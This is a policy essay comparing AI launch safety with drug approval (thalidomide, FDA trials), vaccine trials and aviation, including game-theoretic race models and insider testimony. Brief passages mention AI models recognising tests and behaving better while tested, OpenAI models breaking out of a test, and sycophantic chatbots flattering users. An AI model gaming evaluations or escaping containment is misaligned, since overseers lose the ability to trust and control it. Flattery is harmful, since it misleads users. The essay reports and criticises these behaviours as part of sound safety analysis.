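Amodei once told Congress that AI models would soon be like cars or aeroplanes, useful machines "that can be lethal if designed badly or misused", and should have to pass rigorous tests. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* calls this comparison disingenuous. The page is from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and it reports that Amodei himself estimates a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe.

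No regulator would approve an aircraft with a 10% chance of killing everyone on board, and an AI catastrophe would also harm people who hadn't chosen to take the risk. Aviation also gets safer because people learn from crashes. After the MAX crashes, investigators could recover the flight data, engineers could rewrite the software, and the rest of the world could carry on. There might be no chance to correct the mistake after the kind of disaster Amodei has in mind.

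This is a strong objection to treating aviation's precautions as sufficient for the most dangerous future models. It doesn't justify doing less than aviation does, and it hardly applies to a chatbot that flatters its users or edits photos to undress strangers, because ordinary testing and incident response can deal with harm on that scale.

If Anyone Builds It also warns against expecting careless companies to fail. Boeing and Volkswagen are still among the largest companies in their industries, even though Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Customers evidently don't punish companies enough for cutting corners, so outside checks are still needed.

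## Thalidomide and drug trials: testing what nobody can predict

Drug developers can rarely calculate what a new molecule will do inside a person, so they give it to a few people, then to more, and watch what happens. In this respect a new AI model is more like a drug than an aircraft, whose engineers can calculate roughly how often a sensor will fail. Drug companies were slow to adopt testing in stages, and did so mostly because governments made them after people had died.

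### How thalidomide reached the market

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It also relieved morning sickness and became one of the world's best-selling drugs. It was sold in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). Doctors received free samples to give to pregnant patients, and some advertisements called the drug "free from untoward side effects", as *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* reports.

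Grünenthal tested thalidomide on animals, which survived even high doses. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company extrapolated these results to people and printed leaflets that recommended the drug to pregnant women. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* adds that nobody screened it in humans before the licensing authorities approved it.

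One warning came before the launch. An employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and on Christmas Day 1956 she had a daughter without ears, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* A single birth proves very little, but a company that systematically tracked the people taking its drug would have had a reason to look further.

The drug harmed embryos exposed to it between about the 20th and 36th day after conception. Many of the children had severely shortened arms or legs, and others had damaged eyes, ears or hearts. Vargesson puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* gives roughly 8,000, plus 5,000 to 7,000 who may have died in the womb. No one identified the cause until 1961, when two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia,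 did so independently.

### Why Frances Kelsey refused

The United States had already had its own drug disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine for infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison found in antifreeze and killed 107 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug could go on sale automatically, as Smithsonian Magazine explains.

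Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had helped identify the 1937 poison when she was a student. She joined the FDA in 1960 and a month later received the William S. Merrell Company's application to sell thalidomide. She thought it sounded too good to be true. Merrell relied heavily on doctors' testimonials, and Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, described one section as "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". She turned the application down, so Merrell had to submit more evidence and the 60 days began again.

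In February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients with nerve damage in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide. She concluded that Merrell had known about the damage and hadn't been open about it. In May she wrote to the company that the "burden of proof that the drug is safe ... lies with the applicant," and asked for evidence that the drug wouldn't harm a fetus. After months of calling, writing and visiting, Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, then complained to her boss, who backed her. Kelsey rejected the application four times, and Merrell withdrew its fifth attempt after the news from Europe.

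Kelsey hadn't predicted the birth defects. She refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence was inadequate, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, and her first refusal came before she had read about the nerve damage. It was enough that Merrell hadn't shown what the drug would do to people. She also had the authority to refuse. "The responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs," she said, as quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can only make recommendations to the people who want to sell the model.

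Luck also helped. Thalidomide was only Kelsey's second application, so she didn't yet have a backlog that might have made her miss the deadline. The protection was still incomplete, because Merrell had sent the drug to 1,267 doctors for "investigational" use while its application was pending. The FDA later linked 10 of the 17 American cases to those supplies. *Orphans in the Market* explains that companies at the time could give an experimental drug to any qualified investigator as long as they labelled it as experimental. Although Merrell's distribution resembled a staged release, stages protect people only if somebody collects the results of each one before starting the next.

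### The 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but had little support. In July 1962, his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, and by October Congress had unanimously passed his revised bill.

The new law stopped drugs from going on sale just because the FDA had missed a deadline. Companies had to prove through well-controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. Trial participants had to give informed consent, and companies had to report serious side effects after approval.

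Requiring proof of effectiveness wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames it for entrenching animal tests, even though thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice. That is a fair warning about relying on mice, but rabbits and monkeys are more sensitive to the drug. Vargesson reports that drug testers now use several species and that the disaster hasn't been repeated. The choice of test matters for AI too, as GPT-4o's lower scores in longer conversations suggest.

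### The stages of a trial

A modern drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. The participant numbers below are typical figures from the FDA. The pass rates come from BIO, an American industry group that followed drugs in development from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | People | What it is meant to find | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | A tolerable dose and the most obvious side effects | 52% |
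| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, sometimes far more | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and its commoner side effects | 58% |
| Application for approval | No new patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 91% |
| After approval | Thousands to millions | Rare or slow side effects | |

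If 1,000 drugs enter phase 1, about 520 reach phase 2, 150 reach phase 3, 87 are submitted for approval and 79 are approved. Companies spend heavily on these drugs and presumably test only the ones they expect to work, yet more than nine in ten fail.

Drug trials are a form of staged release, with a decision at each step. The company can stop after any phase, and the FDA can halt a trial that looks too dangerous. In phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison group, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. An independent committee often checks the results during the trial and can recommend stopping early.

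Even a large trial will miss rare harms. By the same 3/*n* rule as for AI models, a side effect that none of 1,500 trial participants has after taking a drug could still affect up to about one in 500 people. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in the trial, but it would harm about 100 of the first million people who take the drug after its launch.

Drug companies and regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, although this is the weakest stage. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A company has much less reason to hurry once its product is earning money.

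### Approval without a full explanation

Medical theory is often good enough to suggest a drug but too weak to show that it is safe. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The treatment made sense, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die and the drugs reliably made those heartbeats less frequent. Then researchers tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in a randomised trial of about 1,500 patients. After ten months, 63 of the patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Doctors treating patients one at a time hadn't noticed the harm, because some heart patients die anyway.

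Doctors also use some drugs without fully understanding how they work. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and thalidomide itself is back in use for complications of leprosy and for the cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998, 12 years before scientists identified the main protein it acts on, and in 2015 Vargesson still considered it unclear how the drug damages an embryo. Doctors can use it because they know from experience who must never take it, and strict programmes check that patients aren't pregnant.

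Pharmacologists test drugs on people because they can't work out a drug's effects from its structure. AI developers are in much the same position. They can't work out from a model's code or training data how it will treat a lonely teenager, and that is a reason to test more.

### How the Covid-19 vaccines went faster

New vaccines had usually taken years to develop. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on December 11 that year.

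The companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps they would normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech ran one continuous trial, adding thousands of people for the later phases once early results on dose and safety allowed. Manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments encouraged this by paying in advance. Regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. If a vaccine had failed, the main extra loss would have been money.

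The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine still went through a large randomised trial, in which about 44,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, in roughly equal groups. In the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had caught Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). The FDA also insisted on a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose. The White House objected because this practically ruled out authorisation before the November election, but the FDA went ahead with the requirement.

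The race for a Covid-19 vaccine was at least as intense as the one in AI. In September 2020, the chief executives of nine rival companies publicly promised not to seek approval until a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. That promise was easier to make than a promise by Anthropic to pause alone would be, because the FDA would probably have rejected an application that any rival submitted too early.

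Monitoring then found a harm that the trials had been too small to detect. In April 2021, American authorities paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of the nearly 7 million people who had received it developed a rare type of blood clot. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial, enough to rule out only harms more common than about one in 7,000.

AI companies overlap steps in the same way when they test a checkpoint while training continues.

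### The cost of waiting

Slow approval also kills people, because some patients die while a good drug waits for a decision. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell made this "drug lag" famous by comparing the United States with Britain in the decade after the 1962 law. He found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs.

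In a 1985 *Cato Journal* article, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while its extra caution compared with foreign regulators prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The range for deaths is wide because nobody can know which drugs would have saved whom. Even so, his lowest estimate of the harm is about twice his highest estimate of the benefit. Regulators also have a bias towards delay, because newspapers report on people harmed by a bad drug, while people harmed by a late one usually don't know it.

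This is a serious argument against slow regulators but a weak one against trials, because Wardell and Gieringer compared the FDA with other countries' authorities, which also expected companies to test their drugs. The FDA also got faster without giving up trials. From 1992, it could charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the quicker reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000 through drugs that later proved unsafe. The FDA also created faster routes for urgent drugs. More than half of the products it approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one special designation or expedited route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

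The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) warns that government approval would delay new AI models as it has delayed medicines. Delay would do real harm in AI too, particularly to people who use models in medical research or to fix security flaws. But most users already have last month's model, which is nearly as good, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing. Early access for those with an urgent need would reduce the harm further. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain important software.

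### What carries over to AI

The first difficulty is deciding what to approve. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers change their AI models constantly, and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a model counts as new. OpenAI's argument that its Pro models needed no separate system card raised the same question. Drug regulators partly address this by asking for less evidence when a company makes a small change to an approved product. For AI, a standard set of automated tests could cover every update, with longer trials for new models.

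AI models also have no single use or dose. The FDA approves a drug for particular patients with a particular illness, and testers know from long experience to check the liver and the heart. The same AI model may write software, discuss a divorce and explain chemistry. No trial can cover all of a model's uses, but a regulator could require separate evidence for the riskiest ones, such as medical advice.

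A more awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Drugs can't do this, but patients and doctors may act differently if they know who is getting the drug, so researchers keep that from them. AI developers need something equivalent. Replaying records of real work, as OpenAI does, partly meets that need, but it will work less well if models get better at telling replays from real use.

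AI companies already run randomised trials. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was one, and it included far more users than most drug trials have patients. Its weakness was that it measured users' approval as a proxy for their welfare, which proved as misleading as using a regular heartbeat as a proxy for survival. OpenAI could have used the same test to count how often the new version endorsed a harmful plan.

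AI models should be quicker to test than drugs, whose effects on the body may take months to appear. FDA reviewers take six to ten months over an application, but outside testers of AI models typically get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Two groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers might not need six months, but a few days is very little for a product with so many uses.

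### A proposal for approving models

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out a detailed approval scheme for frontier models. He based it mainly on aircraft certification, but it has the feature that people usually mean by "an FDA for AI", which is that a company can't release a product until a regulator has accepted the results of its tests. It would apply to any model whose training needs more than some large amount of computing power, and it has four steps:

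1. Before training, the company describes the model, estimates how capable it will become and agrees on security measures. The regulator must authorise the training.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the company will have to show, and the company plans an experiment for each requirement.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

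Starting before training is the most important difference from drug approval. A failed drug does no harm on a shelf, but somebody could steal an unreleased model, or it could break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that licensing only the release might be inadequate, partly because companies use models internally first. Agreeing on the experiments in advance also prevents a company from picking the easiest test after seeing the results.

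Salvador acknowledges several problems with the scheme. A company might secretly use a model without approval. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, and too much paperwork could slow American companies down. The missing requirements and experiments are the most serious problem, because they come directly from the unsolved science. The scheme would probably work best for measurable abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and worst for a model's honesty in situations that no tester has imagined.

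Kelsey's example shows that a regulator can reject poor evidence without knowing what is wrong with the product. But if companies had to prove their models safe, no frontier model could pass today. The FDA doesn't demand perfect safety. It approves cancer drugs with terrible side effects when the patients would otherwise die. An AI regulator would also have to weigh benefits against risks, and say openly how much risk it accepted.

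### The critics

Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on regulators being able to identify the product, see that tests are taking place and estimate the chance of known harms, and that AI doesn't yet meet these conditions. AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Banks had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, but they suggest that governments first learn from looser rules and better tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches such a path, which begins with companies sharing their test results and may later let regulators authorise releases.

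Other critics oppose the idea itself. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to add little security and to harm competition. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, fears that an approval agency would serve the big companies or punish the government's enemies. But Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds the informal American system worse. In the summer of 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order so hard to carry out that it shut the models down, then had to negotiate privately to bring them back. Londoño objects that the government provided no public standard, published reasoning or proper way to appeal, which an agency like the FDA would at least have to provide.

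In July 2026, a departing White House adviser said that President Trump had no plans for an "FDA for AI" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on December 4, would require independent testing before companies use or release dangerous systems.

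Anthropic drafted its own bill. Under it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Thalidomide did far more harm than that. But in the spring of 1961, Kelsey had only Merrell's weak application and some reports of nerve damage. If she had needed to show that the drug threatened more than 50 people with serious injury, she would probably have had to let the company sell it.

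## Why the precautions were skipped: comparing the explanations

Companies rarely say publicly why they skipped a precaution. Outsiders have to infer the reason from what the company would have given up by taking the precaution, what it said, and what later made it change.

| Case | Missing precaution | Available? | Cost | Stated reason | What changed the company's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
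| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Enough time for tests | Yes | A later launch | A week was enough | Not much; a year later testers reported having days |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A launch test for sycophancy | Yes, in a basic form | Probably days | Users had liked the model | Public complaints |
| Tests and reports, 2025 to 2026 | Longer tests, and safety reports at launch | Yes | Some delay, or only the writing | Automation; a report on its way; a model that didn't need one | Unclear, though California now requires reports |
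| Grok, 2025 to 2026 | Tests of changes, staged release, a safety report | Yes | Hours to weeks | A coding mistake; "bad actors" | Public outrage and investigations |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | Isolation and full monitoring | Mostly | About 20% more computing power for monitored work | Full testing needed reduced safeguards | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | A firm promise to pause | Yes | Possibly years of delay | Stopping alone might make the world less safe | Its view of its rivals, the evidence and politics |
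| Boeing 737 MAX | A second sensor and a proper failure analysis | Yes | Possibly $200 million or more, if it had led to simulator training | Pilots would correct the fault | Two crashes, a grounding and a new law |
| Thalidomide | Careful human trials before sale | Yes | Later sales | Animals had survived high doses | Thousands of injured children, then new laws |

In most of these cases the company could have taken the precaution at a modest cost, and it changed course only after the public had seen the harm. Anthropic is the only company in the table that said a precaution might do more harm than good.

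### What each explanation predicts

If companies skip precautions because of commercial pressure, we would expect them to cut the most when a rival is about to launch, restore precautions when a rule requires them of every competitor, and drop expensive precautions before cheap ones.

If companies skip precautions because they think safety work is futile, the people most pessimistic about alignment would care least about testing. A company would also become less careful after getting bad news about alignment.

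The prediction about rivals' launches is hard to test because AI companies launch so often. Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which releases an important model once every three months on a random date. The chance that at least one of them launches within a week of any given day is about 51%, even if none of the companies is reacting to the others. The chance of a launch within one day is about one in eight, so the one-day gap between GPT-4o and Google's event in May 2024 is slightly better evidence of a race than a one-week gap would be. But the claim that the two were linked comes only from the Raines' lawsuit.

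The prediction about binding rules fits the evidence better. Covid-19 vaccine makers still ran full trials while racing each other, because the FDA expected them. But Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX even though it and Airbus both had to get their aircraft approved. A common rule evidently removes the advantage of skipping a precaution only if somebody enforces it.

Perceived futility predicts the wrong direction for OpenAI in 2026, when the company responded to discouraging news about alignment with stricter rules.

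### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal account of commercial pressure, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates all of the AI cases. It describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

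The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth about 0.9 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.009. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway,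 which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut has also fallen to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the loss.

In general, the equilibrium for *n* teams is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which means complete safety. In this example, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

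Surprisingly, the risk in the paper's example rises if the teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's. It goes from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is behind, or to hurry if it is leading and can see a rival close behind.

These teams know how well safety precautions work, but they skip them anyway. So commercial pressure can lead to reckless launches even when teams don't believe that precautions are futile.

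The model is less useful for explaining why companies skip precautions that take little time. When *µ* is 1, the most capable team's advantage over the least capable one equals what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them would gain a team half that advantage or less, so that *µ* is 2 or more, two teams with full enmity will choose complete safety. A sycophancy test that takes a few days, or a model card that reports finished tests, can hardly decide who wins. The model can therefore explain why a company refuses to pause for a year, but it gives no reason to expect xAI to skip a test that takes hours.

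The model also assumes a single race with one winner, a disaster that destroys everything for everyone, and teams that choose their safety level only once. None of these assumptions closely fits the chatbot market, where companies launch repeatedly and can watch what their rivals do.

### What later models change

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

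Suppose profits grow at 20% a year when both firms race, safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing once the hazard exceeds 10% a year. The threshold is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety research relative to a racing firm and *α* − *β* is the growth rate of profits when both race. The firms race when the hazard is low, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. In between, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, and the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

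Perceived futility also matters in this formula. If the firms believed that safety research was barely advancing, *g* would be close to zero, and the hazard would have to approach 20% before the firms gained from holding back together. Pessimism about safety research can therefore make a profit-seeking firm race harder, so commercial pressure and futility are not entirely separate explanations.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This seems to be the opposite of the 2013 result on information, but the teams in that model make one choice they can't change, while the firms here can react to what they see. The newer assumption is closer to how AI companies behave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest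 could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is much gloomier and comes closest to a theory of futility. Suppose a company expects a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost it 1,000, whether it or its rival deploys a powerful AI first. Going first also brings it a prize worth 50. It therefore expects to lose 50 if it goes first and 100 if it waits, so it goes first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the decision, because the extra loss is the same either way. Tan calls the conditions under which companies rationally deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and the result a "fatalistic equilibrium".

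The cancellation works only if the company's own restraint doesn't change the danger. If waiting cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, the company would expect to lose 40 by waiting and 50 by going first, so it would wait. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that this applies before a race has started. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI's two pauses after its security incidents are modest evidence against this, but they lasted only weeks, and OpenAI kept developing new models.

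Other models specify who suffers when a careless company has an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer risks losing what it has gained, and following the safety rules half the time halves that risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which a careless company earns 2.4 points a round against a careful rival, who earns 0.6. Two careful companies earn 1 point each, and two careless ones earn 2 each. A company always earns more in a round by being careless, and the only deterrent is a possible setback for the winner at the end. People played this game in more varied ways than language models did, so the temperament of a company's leader may matter more than equilibrium theory implies.

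The size and certainty of the setback therefore matter. Boeing eventually paid heavily for the MAX. None of the authorities investigating Grok's images had announced a penalty eleven months later. Tan proposes making careless deployers liable and sharing the winner's prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a prize-sharing agreement to the 2013 model.

### What insiders can prove

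Evidence that a motive was present has to come from people and documents, because theoretical models can only show that it would have been sufficient. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had come second to products. Tan cites that year's resignations as evidence that companies were trading safety for speed. The resignations are decent evidence that safety staff were losing arguments about priorities. Leike didn't think the work was hopeless, since he went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic.

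David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is more informative because he was close to the launches. He spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*.

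Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He also argued that a company that learns by trial and error will inevitably have failures, and that the stakes of those failures are growing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

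Robinson's account of constant launches supports the commercial pressure explanation, but he puts more weight on habit. His account also contradicts the idea that precautions are pointless, since he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants' slow planning and layers of backup. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

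Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic the month before, after four months there. He had moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Philbrick (2026) quotes in *Slate*. In the more careful version that Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, Coxon said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. So his testimony about Anthropic is mostly a prediction about what competition will lead it to do.

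According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. The signatures suggest that many experts think competition is a problem and that governments could do something about it, though they aren't evidence about any particular launch.

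In the most recent testimony, from November 2026, more than two dozen anonymous sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, but others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

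That is close to a direct test of the perceived futility explanation, which fails it because the employees who most doubted that AI could be controlled were asking for more restraint.

But people who speak to reporters or resign in public aren't a representative sample. Someone who has concluded that testing is a waste of time has no reason to call a journalist, and people who think alignment is hopeless are also unlikely to be put in charge of launches. Safety staff can reliably describe what happened to their own work, such as a shortened test or an ignored warning, but they usually have to guess why an executive chose a launch date.

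The companies' own statements need to be discounted for a different reason, because executives who call for a slowdown may gain from it, even if they are sincere. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

### Whether people who judge risk should own shares

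Many employees of AI companies are paid partly in equity, so someone who advises against a launch may be advising against their own financial interests. Suppose a safety reviewer owns $2 million of equity and expects a cancelled launch to lower the company's value by 5%. Recommending cancellation would cost the reviewer $100,000 if the company agreed, while approving a model that turned out to be harmless would cost nothing.

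This is an argument for paying risk assessors in cash, with no bonus tied to sales or the share price. Other industries already accept the principle. For example, FDA employees generally can't own shares in the drug companies they regulate. Boeing's safety checkers, however, had much less independence.

Equity can give people a reason to prevent disasters, since shareholders lose money if one ruins the company. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the disaster does to everyone else. Equity also does little to discourage harms the company won't have to pay for. And if shares make up most of the pay in the industry, a company that offered its safety staff only ordinary salaries might lose the best of them to other teams. It would have to pay them enough extra cash to make up for the missing shares.

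Equity affects resignations too. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months before that. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. 爱范儿 quotes readers of Robinson's essay who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company over safety to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. That seems reasonable, and the same disclosure from the people who approve launches would be at least as useful.

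No public evidence shows that equity changed the outcome of any launch in the table, and banning reviewers from holding it would still leave OpenAI's final decision with its chief executive. The argument for paying reviewers in cash is still good, because a rule against conflicts of interest, like the ban on referees betting on their own matches, doesn't require proof that anyone has been corrupt.

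### Evidence that futility changes behaviour

There is little direct evidence that AI companies skip precautions because they think them futile. No public survey seems to have asked the people who approve launches whether they dropped a test because they thought it was pointless. Answers to such a survey could be unreliable, since "we ran out of time" and "it wouldn't have helped" are both convenient excuses.

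Among decision-makers, only Anthropic's leaders have set out the argument at length, and mainly against long pauses. Musk's remark about being partly reconciled to a bad outcome is only indirect evidence. Coxon offers a little evidence about how such beliefs work inside a company. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the race may partly create the belief that somebody else will do it anyway.

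Psychologists have better evidence for the general mechanism. In a 1974 experiment, Donald Hiroto exposed students to a loud noise that some could switch off and others couldn't. The students who had lacked control were later worse at escaping a noise they could have stopped. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) pooled 65 studies of how people respond to threats, mostly to their health. People were more likely to protect themselves if they believed the protection worked.

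So an engineer who expects a test to be useless would plausibly put less effort into it. But these studies are about individuals protecting themselves, while a launch decision involves a committee, a revenue target and a danger that falls mostly on other people. Another possible explanation comes from economic theory. Tan cites a model by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing the risk.

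Expecting the worst doesn't have to lead to resignation, though. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research early in a period of rapid progress. Compared with full-speed development, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic scenario, and from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic one. The numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. Under those assumptions, the risk falls further in the more pessimistic scenario (24 percentage points compared with 11), so a consistent pessimist would have more reason to do safety research.

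### Habit, happy users and missing standards

Some precautions lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned, and they gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules, and that schedule pressure had become so ordinary that it shaped what they saw as reasonable.

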